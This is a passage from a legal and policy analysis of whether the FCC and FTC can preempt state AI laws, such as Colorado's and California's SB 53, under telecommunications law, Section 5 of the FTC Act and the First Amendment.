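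Courts have found that costs alone can have a prohibitive effect, but in very different circumstances. The First Circuit, for example, struck down a Puerto Rico town's fee of 5 percent of a telephone company's gross revenue. That fee fell directly on the company and, together with other requirements, placed a significant burden on it. It would be much harder to show that the cost of another company's safety reports effectively prohibits a telephone company from providing service. The result would probably be the same if the telephone company developed an advanced model itself, because it could file the reports and still connect calls.

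Even if the FCC got past that step, California could invoke section 253(b), which protects competitively neutral state requirements that are necessary for purposes such as public safety and consumer rights. SB 53 does not favor one telephone company over another, and California would defend it as a safety law, though the state would have to show that the reports were necessary. If that defense failed, the FCC could preempt the law under section 253(d) only "to the extent necessary" to remove the barrier. The FCC might free telephone companies from some burden, but the duty would still apply to AI developers generally.

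The FCC would have a much better case against a state rule on how telephone companies run their own networks. For example, a state might forbid them to let AI reroute calls around a damaged line unless an engineer approves each change. That rule would bind the telecommunications provider itself and restrict how it provides the service.

The FCC has preempted similar rules before. In 1997 it struck down Texas requirements that some new telephone companies build out their own networks. It objected that the requirements restricted the "means or facilities" a company could use and, separately, that they cost too much. A ban on automated rerouting similarly restricts the means of providing service.

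The FCC would still need evidence of effects such as longer outages or abandoned expansion plans. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sprint v. County of San Diego* (2008) that the mere possibility of a prohibition is not enough. The state could reply that human approval protects emergency calls, which might bring the rule within section 253(b). But the dispute would be about telephone service, and the FCC could win it.

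A victory there would be narrow, and the FCC could not use it against a similar rule for hospitals. The FCC would also have a weak case against a law requiring every business to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, even though telephone companies use chatbots for customer service. Complying would cost those companies something, but a short notice seems unlikely to keep them from offering telephone service.

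### The missing disclosure standard

Section 6 of EO 14365 calls for an FCC proceeding that would go beyond the September 2025 inquiry by considering a reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws. The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding as of early December 2026, but it has not missed its deadline, because the deadline depends on a Commerce Department list that is overdue.

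The FCC followed up on its inquiry in June 2026, when *Build America* (2026) proposed rules for wireline networks. The rules concern permits and fees, and the list of topics does not include AI. One proposal would presume that a state or local government violates section 253 if it takes more than 120 days to act on a company's application to use public land. In a footnote, the FCC said it was considering whether to open preemption proceedings against certain state and local requirements that commenters had complained about, but it did not say which ones. Reply comments on the proposal were due November 5.

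One part of the FCC's June proposal could matter for AI later. It would stop states from imposing longer delays or higher fees on a telephone network because the network also carries other services, such as broadband. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), the final version added state regulation of broadband prices as an example of a rule that could be presumptively unlawful. That addition might let the FCC recover some of the authority it lost in the New York case. The proposal could also strengthen a challenge to state limits on AI that runs a shared network. It would not obviously protect a chatbot that only sends its answers over that network, because the FCC's reasoning depends on the network's use for telecommunications.

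The FCC's power to make even these rules is uncertain. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, supported asking for comments but doubted that section 253(d) allows blanket preemption. The provision directs the FCC to preempt laws that violate the section, and she reads its phrase "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" as a power to judge individual laws case by case. She asked whether a broader reading would survive *Loper Bright*. Her objection would apply at least as strongly to an order preempting state AI laws as a category.

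A disclosure standard for AI models would need a source of authority other than section 253, which lets the FCC remove barriers to telecommunications but does not let it write reporting rules for AI developers. Feld considers several alternatives and finds none that works. Section 201(b) bans unreasonable practices, but only in telecommunications services, and section 303 covers wireless services. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 tells the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband, but the FCC decided in 2018 that this section gave it no regulatory power. Spiwak considers that question open, but AI safety reports would do little to spread broadband either way.

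That leaves ancillary authority, the FCC's power to regulate something closely related to a service it oversees when it must do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it. The FCC has used this authority to preempt some state regulation of internet calling. But in *American Library Association v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the FCC require copy protection in devices that receive television broadcasts, because the FCC's authority did not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. AI developers train and test their models before any user sends a message, so a rule about disclosing those tests would face the same objection.

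Even a valid standard would displace only the state laws that conflicted with it. It might override parts of SB 53 if the FCC deliberately set a maximum level of disclosure. It would not override Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, which does not concern disclosure.

The standard could also backfire on the people who want less regulation. To preempt state disclosure laws, the FCC would have to persuade a court that the Communications Act gives it power over AI models. Spiwak warns that stretching the Act this way could vastly expand the agency's authority, and a later FCC could use that authority to impose stricter rules than the states had.

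## The FTC and the ban on deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies to most industries, so the FTC does not have to show that a chatbot is a kind of telephone service. But Section 5 forbids companies to mislead people, and few state AI laws, if any, require companies to do so.

### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company violates Section 5, whatever its motive, if it makes a representation, omits information or follows a practice that is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances. A representation, omission or practice is material if it is likely to affect which product the consumer chooses or how the consumer uses it.

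The FTC has applied this test to AI. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado for overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a joint comment to the agency that in each case the FTC challenged a claim about what a product could do.

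EO 14365 told the FTC chairman to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC released its nine-page draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The vote was 2-0. The FTC is supposed to have five commissioners, but in March TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, noted that it had only two, both from the same party.

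The FTC argues that AI companies lead buyers to expect accurate outputs, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other aim deceives them. It concludes that a state law requiring such steering conflicts with Section 5 and that federal law therefore preempts it. In its press release, the FTC (2026) gave the example of Colorado's AI law, which it said "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models to serve the state's ideology.

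### What Colorado's law requires

Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability, according to the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Artificial Intelligence*. Because this definition included impact, an AI system could violate the law without considering race if its results unlawfully disfavored one racial group. Some companies would probably have adjusted their models to meet their duty of reasonable care, but the law did not require anyone to produce false outputs.

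The legislature had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination by the time the FTC released its draft, News From The States reported. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. Developers must supply specified documentation, and businesses that use the technology must notify the people it affects. If someone sues for discrimination under the state's existing laws, SB 26-189 governs how to divide the fault between the developer and the business. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise supported.

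The FTC objects to the provision on fault because a developer that could be liable for its customers' discrimination might alter its model to reduce the risk, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC calls it "predictable" that a company might do this and hide the loss of accuracy, but that is a guess about how companies will respond. In his order, Trump asked about laws that *require* altered outputs, and Colorado's law does not require them.

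### Testing the argument on a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants on how well they are likely to perform. The company discovers that the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, which lowers women's scores on average. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, the company makes the software ignore the gaps.

Each new score is a prediction, not a false statement, and the change could make the predictions better or worse. Ignoring employment gaps might improve accuracy if the model had learned to penalize them from the decisions of managers who were prejudiced against mothers, but it might reduce accuracy a little if gaps do predict performance. Neither version of Colorado's law requires a false output, such as crediting applicants with degrees they never earned.

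Whether the change misleads employers depends on what the seller told them. The FTC claims more broadly that AI companies in general have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best possible output. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), who directed the agency's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objects that the FTC has not provided the evidence it normally requires. He notes that it relies on slogans like "Meet your thinking partner", which it would usually dismiss as puffery, or exaggeration that consumers do not take seriously. The FTC is supposed to show, for instance with a survey, that consumers understand an advertisement to make an implied claim when that claim is not clear from the advertisement itself.

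The FTC's main evidence about consumers is that more than 90 percent of the time, they accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, trace the figure to a report by the AI company Anthropic, which found that 8.7 percent of users check facts and claims that matter. They reply that people may be too busy or lazy to check. The figure is also weak evidence about employers, who buy hiring software for a different purpose and may know the law.

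By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. That seems right for many employers, since a biased hiring tool could get them sued. But an employer who expects the seller to obey the law could still want to know how the seller had changed the scores.

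The FTC would have a good case if the seller had made a specific promise. Suppose the seller advertised that the scores reflected predicted performance and nothing else, then secretly changed them for legal reasons and made them somewhat less accurate. That could well be deceptive, and the seller could not defend itself by pointing to Colorado's law. Sayyed accepts this principle and cites *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), where a federal appeals court held that the FTC could find a Section 5 violation even if state law allowed the conduct. But a win against the seller would leave Colorado's law in force, and the seller could solve its problem by correcting the advertisement.

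In a summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC concedes that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. The seller can therefore change the scores to reduce its risk in Colorado and tell employers about the change to satisfy the FTC. Sayyed concludes that there is no impossibility conflict, and that conclusion is hard to dispute.

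The FTC sets a high standard for these disclosures. A company could not bury them in its terms of service, and they would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what buyers expect. That may be awkward for a company whose chatbot has millions of users. It should be easier for the seller of a hiring tool, which can explain the change to each employer before they sign a contract.

Obstacle preemption offers the FTC a better argument. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely by pressuring developers to alter outputs in ways they cannot easily disclose. This is partly true, because developers train large models toward many aims at once and may be unable to say how much one legal duty changed a particular answer. But a law does not conflict with a ban on deception just because it gives someone a reason to deceive. Taxes, for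 example, give companies a reason to hide income, but laws against fraud do not preempt taxes.

The only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), gives its position little support. Michigan had required natural gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the requirement because Congress had given a federal commission comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas rates and facilities. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and gives the FTC no such control over AI.

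### Why the FTC would need a rule

The FTC could answer that Section 5 is an act of Congress, so it can preempt a state law without any new rule. That is true if the state law requires deception. For example, Colorado could not order the seller to change its scores and conceal the change from employers. But courts have read Section 5 to leave most state law in force. TechFreedom cites a 1991 decision by a federal court in Texas, which said that state laws on deceptive practices are valid unless they conflict with federal law so directly that "both cannot stand in the same area".

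To preempt more than that, the FTC would need to create new binding law. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets it issue trade regulation rules, which must "define with specificity" the practices they forbid. The FTC must give advance notice and hold informal hearings, and companies can challenge the result in court. The FTC can issue a policy statement without any of these steps, but policy statements are not binding.

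The Credit Practices Rule is an example of successful FTC preemption. The FTC proposed the rule in 1975 but did not adopt it until 1984. It barred lenders from using certain harsh contract terms, including many that gave them a claim on a borrower's future wages or household belongings. Some states explicitly allowed these terms, and lenders sued, arguing that the FTC was improperly overriding state law.

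In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the FTC had written the rule to displace state laws only when they directly conflicted with it. Courts have consistently refused to let the FTC take over an entire field of law.

A judge could compare the Credit Practices Rule with a state statute and see which contract terms the two treated differently. The same comparison would be much harder with a ban on ideological steering. The FTC admits in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

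Disclosure would also be a problem for a specific rule. To create a direct conflict with Colorado's law, the FTC might forbid the seller to ignore employment gaps for the sake of fairness, even if the seller told every employer. But an employer who knows about the change has not been misled, so the FTC would have to call the practice unfair rather than deceptive. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The draft takes no position on unfairness. EPIC argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself likely to be unfair, and cites the FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The agency found that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had injured consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people.

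Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubt that even a rule issued under Section 18 could preempt state AI laws. They argue that setting national standards for AI outputs is a major question, and that Section 5's general wording does not clearly authorize it. They also cite the FCC's attempt in 2008 to enforce a 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file sharing. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order in 2010, writing that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

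FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar point in a 2024 dissent about franchise contracts, where he objected to agencies announcing "*de facto* rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". He did at least invite comments, unlike the FDA in *Wyeth*. TechFreedom had urged him to do so, partly because courts give more respect to agency interpretations issued after public comment. But that respect would not make the statement a rule.

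### The First Amendment objection

Many critics were more worried about free speech than about preemption. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC cannot police a company's accuracy claims without deciding what is accurate. They cite a 2004 petition asking the agency to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman at the time, declined because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Texas's social media law in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), writing that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

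The disclosures the FTC wants raise another First Amendment problem. The government can require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think this could include a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. But they argue that the FTC cannot make a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, because that would force the company to take the government's side in a political dispute.

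The FTC's examples strengthen these objections. Sayyed points out that they concern "equity", "historical injustices" and left-wing ideology, while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, whether or not users expect them. Yet a hidden safety restriction also steers users away from what they asked for. A judge could reasonably suspect that the FTC was targeting a viewpoint.

The agency would probably reply that it is only regulating misleading commercial claims. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reads the draft as saying that the FTC could sue a company that promised a chatbot without a liberal agenda and then instructed it to have one, but could not sue over the agenda itself. That limit would remove much of the First Amendment problem, but it would also leave little of the preemption argument, because a company could follow state law and stop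 making the promise.

The First Amendment objection is weaker for the hiring tool than for a chatbot. The ACLU (2026) notes that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. A numerical score that helps an employer reject an applicant looks less like an editorial judgment than a chatbot's answer about history does. Colorado's revised law covers consequential decisions and excludes AI systems not meant for them, so the FTC's main example is not the best one for a First Amendment objection.

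The critics disagree about whether AI needs more regulation. Szóka and colleagues trust competition to deal with bias, since users can easily compare different chatbots' answers. EPIC defends state AI laws because it thinks companies have failed to regulate themselves. It argues that only Congress can preempt those laws, and that the FTC is trying to scare companies out of obeying them.

### The proposal since July

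Comments on the FTC's proposal closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted or revised it by early December 2026. In July, Arnold & Porter described the preemption theory as untested in court. xAI did not raise that theory against Minnesota's nudification ban.

After Colorado's revised law takes effect in January, a developer sued for its share of the fault in a discrimination case could test the argument that Section 5 preempts the state law. The developer would have to explain why it could not have told its customers how it had changed the model.
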